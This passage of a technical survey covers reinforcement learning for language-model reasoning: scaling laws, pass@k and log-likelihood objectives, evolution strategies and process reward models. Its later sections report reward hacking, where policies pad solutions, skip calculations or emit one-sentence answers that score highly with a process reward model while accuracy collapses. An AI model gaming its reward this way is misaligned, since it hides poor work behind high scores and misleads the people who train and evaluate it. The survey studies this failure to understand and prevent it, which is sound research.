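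Several studies in 2026 fitted a simpler *log-linear* law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The chess study by Shen and colleagues used one, for example. The two laws are compatible because a sigmoid plotted against the logarithm of compute is nearly straight around its midpoint. If $q$ is the share of the total gain made so far, the slope of the sigmoid is

$$\frac{dR}{d\log C} = (A - R_0)\,B\,q(1-q).$$

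As $q$ goes from 30% to 70%, $q(1-q)$ stays between 0.21 and 0.25, so the sigmoid's slope barely changes. The line and the sigmoid diverge only when the gains start to level off.

The early part of a curve can therefore fit very different ceilings. The table shows the points gained on two made-up sigmoids, one with a ceiling 20 points above the starting score and $B = 1.5$, and the other with a ceiling 40 points above it and $B = 1$.

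| Compute, relative to a reference level | Gain with a 20-point limit | Gain with a 40-point limit |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| One half | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Equal | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 times | 14.8 | 16.0 |
| 4 times | 17.8 | 22.9 |
| 16 times | 19.7 | 33.7 |

If training stops at the reference level, the two curves never differ by more than a point, which is less than the noise in many benchmarks. Shen and colleagues similarly note that researchers can't reliably identify a ceiling unless the run is long enough to reach saturation.

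In their Berkeley study of coverage, Cheng and colleagues also tested both laws by fitting the curves to the first 200 updates of two Qwen runs, one trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics and programming. Both laws fitted well, but the ceilings were unreliable. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, the fitted ceiling was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in updates. For the mathematics run on the same benchmark, the sigmoid gave a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint more than a million GPU-hours away.

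Cheng and colleagues then continued both runs to 350 updates, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics benchmarks and the average score, but less reliable for programming and planning. The mathematics run followed the straight line more closely than the mixed run, which began to level off, so the line increasingly overestimated its scores.

This test was in one respect more demanding than the forecast for the 100,000 GPU-hour run, because it included tasks unlike the training problems. But it covered only a doubling of compute, so it gives little support to forecasts for 10 or 100 times as much compute.

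A log-linear law for accuracy must eventually fail, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. In the mathematics run, the fitted line for AIME 2024 rises by about 3.9 points per doubling. If accuracy kept rising at that rate from the run's score of 33% at 200 updates, it would pass 100% at the 18th doubling.

Measures without an upper limit avoid this problem. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on two video games and rated them with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Elo rose log-linearly and allowed good forecasts for up to 100 times as much compute, whereas the average game score did not extrapolate well. The best model size didn't grow steadily in one of the games, and the team argues that scaling laws need not exist for every environment. The agents were small networks, so the result may not carry over to language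 models.

### Model size, repeated data and rollouts per problem

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied how returns depend on model size. They used GRPO to train 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their law describes the error rate $L$, the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong:

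$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N).$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $E(N)$ sets the starting level, and $k(N)$ is the learning efficiency. Each doubling of compute removes the same proportion of the remaining errors. If $k = 0.1$, for example, doubling compute cuts an error rate of 60% to 56%, and one of 30% to 28%.

Larger models learned more efficiently, but the improvement slowed beyond 32 billion parameters. With a small compute budget, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter one, because each update takes less compute in a smaller model and the same budget allows more updates. A law fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted the learning efficiency of the largest model. A law of the same form also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

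This law has no ceiling below 100% accuracy, so it too describes how accuracy rises but not where it levels off. A power law wrongly predicted perfect accuracy for the 100,000 GPU-hour run, which is a reason not to extrapolate this law far.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether training needs a constant supply of new problems. They kept the total number of training examples fixed and repeated smaller sets more often. Using each problem 25 times did no significant harm, but using it 100 times led to overfitting. Training improved results on other mathematics benchmarks but barely changed them on programming and science, and it made larger models worse at logic puzzles.

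A plateau may also mean that training samples too few rollouts per problem. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied this number from 8 to 2,048 in experiments that used about 120,000 GPU-hours. Models trained with fewer rollouts per problem improved quickly and then levelled off, while those trained with more kept improving for longer. Adding rollouts stopped helping beyond a certain number, which was about 512 per problem in one setting.

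Larger groups helped for different reasons depending on how hard the problems were. When the starting model already succeeded in 30–60% of attempts, larger groups mainly made it more reliable. When it succeeded in at most one attempt in 16, they helped training find rare successes and raised coverage. This fits the fact that a group provides no training signal if its attempts all succeed or all fail, which is less likely in a larger group. Khatri and colleagues found that group size had little effect, but they tested only 8 to 32 attempts per problem and used fewer problems with larger groups to keep the batch size constant.

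### Meta's curves for Muse Spark

Meta's announcement *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reports scaling curves for a commercial model. Pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data both grew log-linearly with the number of updates. Accuracy also rose smoothly on held-out tasks. Meta concluded that reinforcement learning was making the model more reliable without reducing the diversity of its reasoning.

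The rise in pass@16 is evidence against a rapid loss of variety, but it doesn't show that the model learned new reasoning, because sharpening can also raise pass@16. In the tests by Yue and colleagues, the starting models often needed more than 16 attempts to overtake the trained ones, so a test with only 16 attempts could miss a loss of coverage. Meta's curve for held-out tasks measures accuracy, so it doesn't show whether coverage grew on those tasks.

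The number of updates is also an imperfect measure of compute, because an update with longer rollouts uses more compute, and rollout length changed during training. Meta rewarded correct answers but penalised long thinking. On some benchmarks, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its solutions again.

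The log-linear growth shows that reinforcement learning was still improving a leading company's model over the range Meta plotted. Like the other straight lines, it can't show how much further the gains would go.

### Mathematics results from leading models

By September 2026, leading models could do far more than the models in these experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. GPT-6 Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The previous best bound was 240.

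Other OpenAI models have solved famous open problems. In May 2026, an internal model that OpenAI described as a general-purpose reasoning model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, a more capable internal model proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, forming a singularity.

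These results show that systems trained partly by reinforcement learning can do more than reproduce solutions from their training text, because nobody had published solutions to these open problems. But the results come from complete systems in which outcome rewards are only one part, so they don't show how much those rewards contributed.

OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's reasoning models are "trained to reason through reinforcement learning", but its section on training doesn't specify the algorithm, the amount of compute or the type of reward. The card therefore doesn't show that a pass-or-fail score produced the improvement.

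The scale of training is another possible cause. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI says it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs. Pretraining has also improved. Meta, for example, says its new pretraining methods reach the same capabilities as its previous model with less than a tenth of the compute. Better pretraining alone should raise scores after reinforcement learning, as it did in the chess experiments.

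SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how software functions without its source code. In OpenAI's benchmark table, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% within four. Astra therefore solved some tasks that Sol failed in four attempts, though Sol might have solved them with more. Astra was not trained from Sol, so the gap may come from any stage of training, and the table doesn't show which.

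Search at inference time adds to the uncertainty. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 10,000 agents and cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). People also chose the target. OpenAI researchers began the effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved.

According to an OpenAI account that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours of searching. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

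Those 130 billion tokens would fill about eight million rollouts of 16,384 tokens, the longest that the Berkeley team allowed in training. A search of that size would almost certainly find a solution that appears once in a million independent attempts, whereas most sampling tests stop at about a thousand. The comparison is rough because the agents worked together, but it shows how a large search with a reliable checker can find solutions that the model would almost never produce in a single attempt.

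In the unit distance proof, the model disproved a conjecture from 1946, and the new part of its reasoning seems to be how it combined existing ideas. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, nine mathematicians who published a simplified version, write that the proof relies crucially on ideas that can be traced, at least in retrospect, to earlier work. In the string experiment by Yuan and colleagues, outcome rewards taught a much smaller model to combine operations it already knew. The same process may have contributed to the proof, but testing this would require giving the same problem and search budget to the version of the model from before reinforcement learning.

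## Trials that keep the scalar reward and change the rest of the recipe

Besides using a scalar reward, standard RLVR maximises the chance of success in one attempt, trains on a fixed set of problems, uses a program to check answers, and follows the gradient of the token probabilities. Any of these choices, rather than the reward, could have caused the loss of coverage in the sampling tests. Researchers have tested this by changing them while still giving each rollout a single number.

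Some models trained with the changed recipes beat the starting model on held-out problems even at the largest number of attempts tested, so a scalar reward doesn't by itself force coverage to shrink. But most of the measured gains are small, and the largest came from a study that also used worked solutions from a teacher model.

### Training for success in several attempts

The simplest change is to maximise pass@k instead of pass@1. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. The chain rule gives

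$$\nabla\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

Pass@1 training follows $\nabla p$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt. Pass@k training multiplies this gradient by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, a factor that *RSPO* (2025) also derives. With $k=8$, the factor is about 7.5 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time and 0.06 for one that it solves half the time. In the second case, eight attempts already include a success 99.6% of the time, so pass@8 has little room to improve.

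The weight given to each problem matters because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. *POPE* (2026) describes how raising the reward on problems the model already solves competes with finding solutions to new ones.

Since $\nabla p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, a problem's contribution to the pass@k gradient is proportional to $kp(1-p)^k$. This is zero at $p=0$ and largest at $p=1/(k+1)$, which is a success rate of 50% for pass@1 training and one in nine for pass@8 training.

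*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an unbiased estimator of this gradient from $n$ rollouts. Each correct rollout gets a reward of $k/n$. Each incorrect one gets $k/n$ times the chance that $k-1$ of the other rollouts, picked at random, include a success. With two successes in eight rollouts and $k=4$, correct rollouts get 0.50 and incorrect ones 0.36. With only one success, incorrect rollouts get 0.21. With five or more, every set of four includes a success, so all the rollouts get 0.50. Training then no longer favours the correct ones, so this objective alone does little to make a model reliable.

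Other estimators of the same gradient give the same result on average, but *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) notes that they weight incorrect rollouts differently when there are few samples.

### Maximising the log of the success rate

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the need to pick a value of $k$. Its method, MaxRL, maximises $\log p$, just as ordinary training on text maximises the log probability of the correct next token. Expanding the logarithm as a series gives

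$$\nabla \log p = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k.$$

The objective therefore combines pass@k for every $k$. A finite group of rollouts can estimate only the first terms of the sum, so MaxRL truncates the sum. Larger groups bring the truncated objective closer to the full one. The table compares the weights on $\nabla p$ at four success rates.

| Objective | Weight | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 10% | $p$ = 50% | $p$ = 90% |
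|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass@8 | $8(1-p)^7$ | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.06 | almost 0 |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| MaxRL, 16 terms | $(1-(1-p)^{16})/p$ | 14.9 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Full log-likelihood | $1/p$ | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

GRPO favours hard problems, but it gives equally large weights to very easy ones. MaxRL changes one line of code to divide the advantage by the average of the group's rewards instead of their standard deviation. With one success in eight rollouts, the correct rollout gets +7 and the others get −1 each. With seven successes, the correct rollouts get +0.14 each, or +1 in total. Under GRPO, the correct rollouts get a total of +2.65 in both cases.

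The main trial trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 updates, each using 256 problems with 16 rollouts per problem. On four held-out benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's pass@1. Its pass@k was also higher than both GRPO's and the starting model's in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models. This is some of the best evidence that changing the objective can widen coverage, although the models were small.

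In a second test, a 360-million-parameter model went through the GSM8K training problems 50 times. GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 passes and lost a lot of coverage. MaxRL improved more slowly but overtook GRPO after about 30 passes, and its pass@k stayed above the starting model's for much of the run.

The advantage may not appear in every setting. *ANCORA* (2026), which uses the same weighting in a system that generates its own problems, reports no large or consistent difference between dividing by the average and dividing by the standard deviation, though those early runs were not a controlled comparison. *RL2ML* (2026) extends the idea by defining objectives between expected reward and maximum likelihood, and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds on the series above.

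*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, suggests that training can favour hard problems too much. It compared weightings on models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Pass@100 was highest when training pushed hardest on problems with success rates between 25% and 40%. By the formula for the peak, this corresponds to training for pass@2 or pass@3. Training directly for pass@100 may therefore be a mistake, even if users will sample 100 attempts.

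Their own method, FADE, adjusts the focus during training. On LiveCodeBench, it beat the best fixed weightings at every $k$ shown. The comparison is between trained models, so it doesn't establish that FADE widened coverage beyond the starting model's.

### Choosing problems and reusing successes

Changing the weights does nothing for a group in which every rollout fails. The alternative is to make success more likely before reinforcement learning begins. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 5% increases the share of eight-rollout groups with at least one success from less than 1% to about a third.

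In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used this idea in three rounds of training. At the start of each round, the model attempted every training problem up to 256 times, to find which ones it solved easily, rarely or never. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems near the limit of the model's ability, and the model learned to imitate them. The model then trained with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include both rare successes and failures.

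Averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while standard RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The curriculum models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which the starting models had failed all 256 attempts, and failed to solve 38 problems that the starting models had solved. But on Qwen3-8B, standard RLVR had higher pass@256 than the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks.

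These are the largest coverage gains among the trials here, but they are hard to attribute to the curriculum because Cai and colleagues didn't test the curriculum and the teacher's solutions separately. Much of the gain may come from distillation, which had already widened coverage in the tests by Yue and colleagues.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and 17% in 256. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, measured 23% in one attempt and 67% in 32 for a distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters. A strict length limit or answer format could explain the difference, and some of the gain might then come from learning to meet that requirement. The pass@1 results are also inconsistent. One curriculum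 model scores 63.9% on MATH500 in the main results but 46.1% in the detailed results, where 63.9% is its score for two attempts.

Reusing what an earlier training run learned can also make success more likely. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) first trains a model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards unanimous groups and loosens the limit on upward updates. It then restarts from the original model and uses the trained one as a guide. In one of every 16 rollouts, the guide replaces any sampled token that the new model rates more than about 1.65 times as probable as the guide does. Guidance is limited to the first 60 updates, and training uses a guided rollout only if its answer is correct.

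The guide replaced fewer than 4% of the tokens, yet more than 70% of the guided rollouts were correct. The table shows average scores on the mathematics contests AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

| Starting model and training method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, replay of complete successful rollouts | 42.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, guided rollouts | 43.3% | 62.4% |
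| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, guided rollouts | 49.7% | 72.8% |

Reusing experience evidently helped, and replacing a few tokens worked better than replaying whole solutions. The method also needs a complete training run to produce the guide, so it uses much more compute in total than one DAPO run. The comparison omits the starting models and stops at 16 attempts, so it gives no evidence of wider coverage.

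Zhou tried to protect coverage by leaving some problems out of the reward-driven update. The starting model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If at least one succeeds, GRPO trains on the problem as usual. If all fail, a KL penalty holds the model close to its starting behaviour on that problem. In Zhou's experiments, this improved pass@1 and coverage over GRPO alone, though other measurements in the paper are unreliable.

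Zhou acknowledges that the method preserves existing solutions and does not discover new ones. It also usually excludes problems with success rates of around 1% or less, where training could widen coverage the most.

### Graders for answers no program can check

For a written proof or an open-ended scientific question, the scalar reward usually has to come from a learned grader. The grader can be a reward model, or a language model that checks the answer against a list of requirements (a *rubric*) and combines the results into one score.

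Grading errors matter most on hard problems. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of flawed ones. If half of the model's proofs are correct, 5% of the accepted proofs are flawed, but if only 1% are correct, 85% of the accepted ones are flawed. Objectives such as pass@k and MaxRL can make this worse, because a problem with a few false acceptances looks the same as a hard problem with a few real successes.

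When the grader's errors are random, correct proofs still get a higher average reward than flawed ones, 0.90 against 0.05 in this example. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the grader always accepts one kind of flawed proof, those proofs get a reward of 1.00, above the 0.90 average for correct proofs, so the policy with the highest reward writes only flawed proofs of that kind. A short training run may improve the model before it starts producing these proofs, but a longer run makes it worse.

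DeepSeek limited its use of reward models for this reason. The *AuxSpec* training on formal specifications worked even though about 10% of the accepted outputs were wrong, so a partly learned grader can be useful. But the error rate can rise as the model learns what the grader accepts, so people would need to check accepted answers at several points in a run to see how long the grader stays reliable.

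### Evolution strategies

*Evolution strategies* (ES) keep the outcome reward but replace the policy gradient. At each update, the software makes $N$ copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and measures how well each one does. It then moves the original weights toward the noise that gave better results:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

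Here $\epsilon_i$ is the noise added to copy $i$, $z_i$ is that copy's reward after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The method needs no gradient of the token probabilities. It raises the average reward of models near the current one, so it favours weights that still work well after small random changes.

Ba and colleagues compared ES with GRPO at equal compute, using 32 noisy copies of the model for ES and eight rollouts per problem for GRPO. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other skills. They trained a fourth model on DeepScaleR, a harder mathematics dataset.

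| Model and tests | Pass@1: start / GRPO / ES | Pass@32: start / GRPO / ES |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, six tests | 41.0 / 42.9 / 41.5 | 80.2 / 79.9 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, six tests | 44.1 / 47.1 / 45.9 | 78.6 / 77.0 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six tests | 60.1 / 61.0 / 59.6 | 83.0 / 81.5 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, four mathematics tests | 47.7 / 52.9 / 49.9 | 77.4 / 78.0 / 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, four other tests | 42.9 / 45.6 / 44.0 | 89.6 / 89.0 / 89.3 |

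ES had higher pass@32 and GRPO had higher pass@1 in every row. Compared with the starting model, ES raised average pass@32 by 0.1 to 1.8 points in four rows and lowered it slightly in the last.

Two of the six tests used after GSM8K training are multiple choice, so random guessing will almost certainly produce at least one right answer in 32 attempts. Without those two tests, the gains over the starting models are 0.4, 1.4 and 0.4 points, mostly from the Countdown number puzzle. ES therefore seems to widen coverage a little on some tasks, but it more clearly avoids the loss of coverage seen with GRPO.

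Ba and colleagues link this benefit to entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. Entropy fell sharply under GRPO in one run but changed little under ES. But entropy can't be the whole explanation, because Decugis and colleagues found in their comparison of weightings that runs with higher entropy tended to have less diverse outputs.

Running ES for the first half of training and GRPO for the second gave the fourth model a pass@1 of 52.3% and a pass@32 of 79.2% on mathematics, each close to the score of whichever method did better on that metric alone. But the same sequence gave Llama a pass@32 of 76.5%, lower than its score with GRPO alone.

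A second study, *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), tested larger models and more attempts, using ES to train models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and drawing up to 128 samples per problem. In the GSM8K experiments, ES usually overtook reinforcement learning at around two attempts, and the starting models never overtook ES. The larger ES models, trained on the harder MATH dataset, also beat models trained with reinforcement learning when both were given many attempts. However, the reinforcement learning models were public ones from other projects, so differences in the training recipes may explain part of the gap.

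Both studies used outcome rewards for ES as well as reinforcement learning, so the difference in coverage must depend partly on how each method turns a scalar reward into an update.

### Sharpness-aware training

*Sharpness-aware* training looks for similarly robust weights but keeps the policy gradient. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, added it to GRPO and two of its variants. On some updates, the software first shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that makes the training loss worse. It computes a new gradient there, restores the original weights, and applies the new gradient to them:

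$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L\!\left(\theta + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L(\theta)\rVert}\right).$$

Here $L$ is the training loss and $\rho$ is the size of the shift. The aim is to avoid weights where a small change would greatly reduce the reward. Kim and colleagues also show that, under certain assumptions, the correction slows the growth of the gap between common and rare correct solutions. Computing the extra gradient made each update only 0.4% slower, because sampling rollouts takes most of the update time.

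They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 7,500 mathematics problems with six rollouts per problem, then drew 256 samples per problem on five held-out benchmarks.

| Change from the starting model | GRPO | Sharpness-aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Problems gained | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| Problems lost | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Net change in coverage | −0.9 points | +3.5 points |

The sharpness-aware version ended with 4.4 points more coverage than GRPO, of which 3.5 came from losing fewer problems and 0.9 from gaining more. Average pass@1 was almost the same, at 15.2% against 15.6%. The evidence for a real increase in coverage is weak because the confidence intervals for pass@256 overlap and three of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. With a 3-billion-parameter model, pass@256 was 60.8% before training, 59.4% after GRPO and 61.4% after the sharpness-aware version, so any gain over the starting model was within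 the margin of error.

On a programming benchmark, sharpness-aware GRPO lost less coverage than standard GRPO, but its pass@1 was 2.2 points lower. Pass@256 fell from 91.5% to 89.6% with the sharpness-aware version and to 85.6% with standard GRPO.

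## Training trials of rewards for each step

All of those methods give each rollout a single number, whereas a *process reward model* (PRM) scores every step of the reasoning. In theory, accurate step rewards let a model learn hard problems with far less computation, and a PRM can rank attempts even when all of them end in a wrong answer. However, a PRM is a trained network that makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning tends to push the model toward outputs that the PRM wrongly scores highly. In the trials so far, small models have usually gained a few points of accuracy when training combined step scores with a final-answer check, but training on step scores alone has often collapsed.

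### Where the step labels come from

The most direct way to get step labels is to ask people. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked labelers at OpenAI to mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, in most cases stopping at the first mistake. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. They then trained a language model to predict the label after each step. To use the labelers' time efficiently, the team mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly. In a simulation, a similar strategy made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient.

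Many teams replace the labelers with a final-answer check. They cut a rollout off after a given step, let the model finish it many times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. Math-Shepherd, a widely used PRM, was trained on data labelled this way. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested several rules for turning the success rate into a label. The simplest marks a step as good if at least one continuation succeeds. Under that rule, a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% gets the same label as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%, so the team also tried rules that reward an increase.

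Labels of this type measure the model's chance of success, which doesn't always reflect whether the step is correct. If a correct step on a hard problem leaves the model with a 5% chance of success, 16 continuations from that step will all fail 44% of the time, and the simplest rule will then mark the step as bad. A wrong step can be marked as good because the model sometimes corrects the mistake later. The labels also take a lot of computation, since a single ten-step solution requires 160 continuations.

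A language model can also act as the judge. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) showed solutions to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and recorded the probability it assigned to a plus or minus sign after each step. If the judge gives three steps a 90%, 80% and 30% chance of being correct, the first mistake is most likely in step three, with a probability of $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 0.50$, compared with 0.22 for no mistake at all. The team scored about 13 solutions together, which makes the judge more reliable, and trained a PRM to find the most likely mistakes. This required no human labels or reference answers.

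*Implicit* PRMs get step scores from outcome labels alone. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model $\pi_\phi$ to tell correct rollouts from incorrect ones, but defines its score for a rollout as a log ratio to a reference model. This score splits into a reward for each token:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

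A token gets a reward of $\beta \log 2$ if $\pi_\phi$ assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does. Outcome labels constrain only the sum of the token rewards, so training does not directly check whether the right tokens get the credit. Even so, adding step labels to the training data did not make these PRMs better at selecting answers.

PRIME, a 2025 method, uses implicit rewards in reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that PRIME keeps training the PRM on new rollouts and their outcomes, so the PRM can adapt as the policy changes. PRIME then adds the token rewards to the outcome reward. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), which applies a similar idea to agents that act over many turns, notes that PRIME works only with pass-or-fail outcomes.

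### How to combine step scores

To rank whole solutions, researchers have to combine each solution's step scores into one number. The table compares five ways of doing this on two made-up solutions. The correct one has three steps, scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The wrong one has a good step (0.9), a bad step (0.2) and then ten harmless restatements (0.95 each).

| Method | Short correct solution | Padded wrong solution |
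|---|---|---|
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Sum | 2.60 | 10.60 |

If step scores are positive, summing them rewards every additional step. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) prove in *EST-PRM* that averaging them rewards padding whenever the new steps score above the existing average. When they inserted restatements into existing solutions, the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rose by more than a tenth in 48% of cases. Taking the minimum or the product resists padding, but a policy can then get a high score by writing very few steps, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

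Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores, which estimates the probability that every step is correct. When they selected among finished solutions, using the minimum instead made little difference (77.6%, against 78.2% for the product).

The choice matters much more in training. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that training on PRM scores with this rule collapsed after 25 updates. The policy learned to write high-scoring steps that discussed how to approach the problem and to leave out the calculations. By update 80, its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

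Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. It replaces each step score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i,$$

and then adds up the new scores as usual. With $T = 0.1$, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 become roughly 0.001, 0.2 and 0.001. The worst step and every step before it therefore get a return of about 0.2, while later steps get almost nothing. With this change, training on the same PRM stayed stable for more than 200 updates.

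### Why good rankings do not guarantee good training

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) was the first large comparison of step and outcome feedback for language models. It tested both on grade-school math problems, including in reinforcement learning, and found that they led to similar rates of wrong answers. Its best results lowered the rate of wrong final answers from the previous record of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the rate of faulty reasoning behind correct answers from 14.0% to 3.4%.

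Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for step labels, but they did not train the model that wrote the solutions. A fixed model produced many solutions per problem, a reward model picked one, and the team checked its final answer. The reward model trained on step labels, which was based on GPT-4, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote.

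The two GPT-4 reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the team also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. The large PRM labeled the solutions in place of the labelers, and every small reward model was trained on the same solutions. The models trained on step labels were better than the others at choosing among 500 solutions per problem, at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues suggest that Uesato and colleagues saw no difference because they used far fewer step labels.

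A best-of-500 test exposes a PRM's flaws much less than training does. In the test, the model writing the solutions never changes, so a flaw in the PRM matters only if one of the 500 solutions happens to trigger it. A typical PURE training run scores 512 rollouts in each of 500 updates, or 256,000 in total, and each update makes the patterns that the PRM overrates more common.

How well a PRM selects solutions can reveal little about how well it works as a training reward. Gadetsky and colleagues trained one PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and another on the same solutions without the labels. When choosing among eight solutions, the two PRMs scored 60.0% and 60.1%. But when they were used as rewards, training collapsed for all three policies with the human-labelled PRM, while two of the three finished training with the unsupervised one.

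The 2025 DeepSeek-R1 report lists process reward models (PRMs) among the team's unsuccessful attempts. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels don't scale. The team also considered reward hacking inevitable with a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM to counter it takes more resources and complicates the process. They found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers, but concluded that in large-scale training the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation.

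### Training on step scores alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with a PRM's score as the only reward, so nothing checked the final answer. With a PRM from the company Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one problem in 30. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. For every problem, the policy wrote a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

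The team used the minimum step score with the Qwen PRM, and this did not prevent the collapse. A one-sentence response with no mathematics contains no mistakes, and its only step score is also its minimum.

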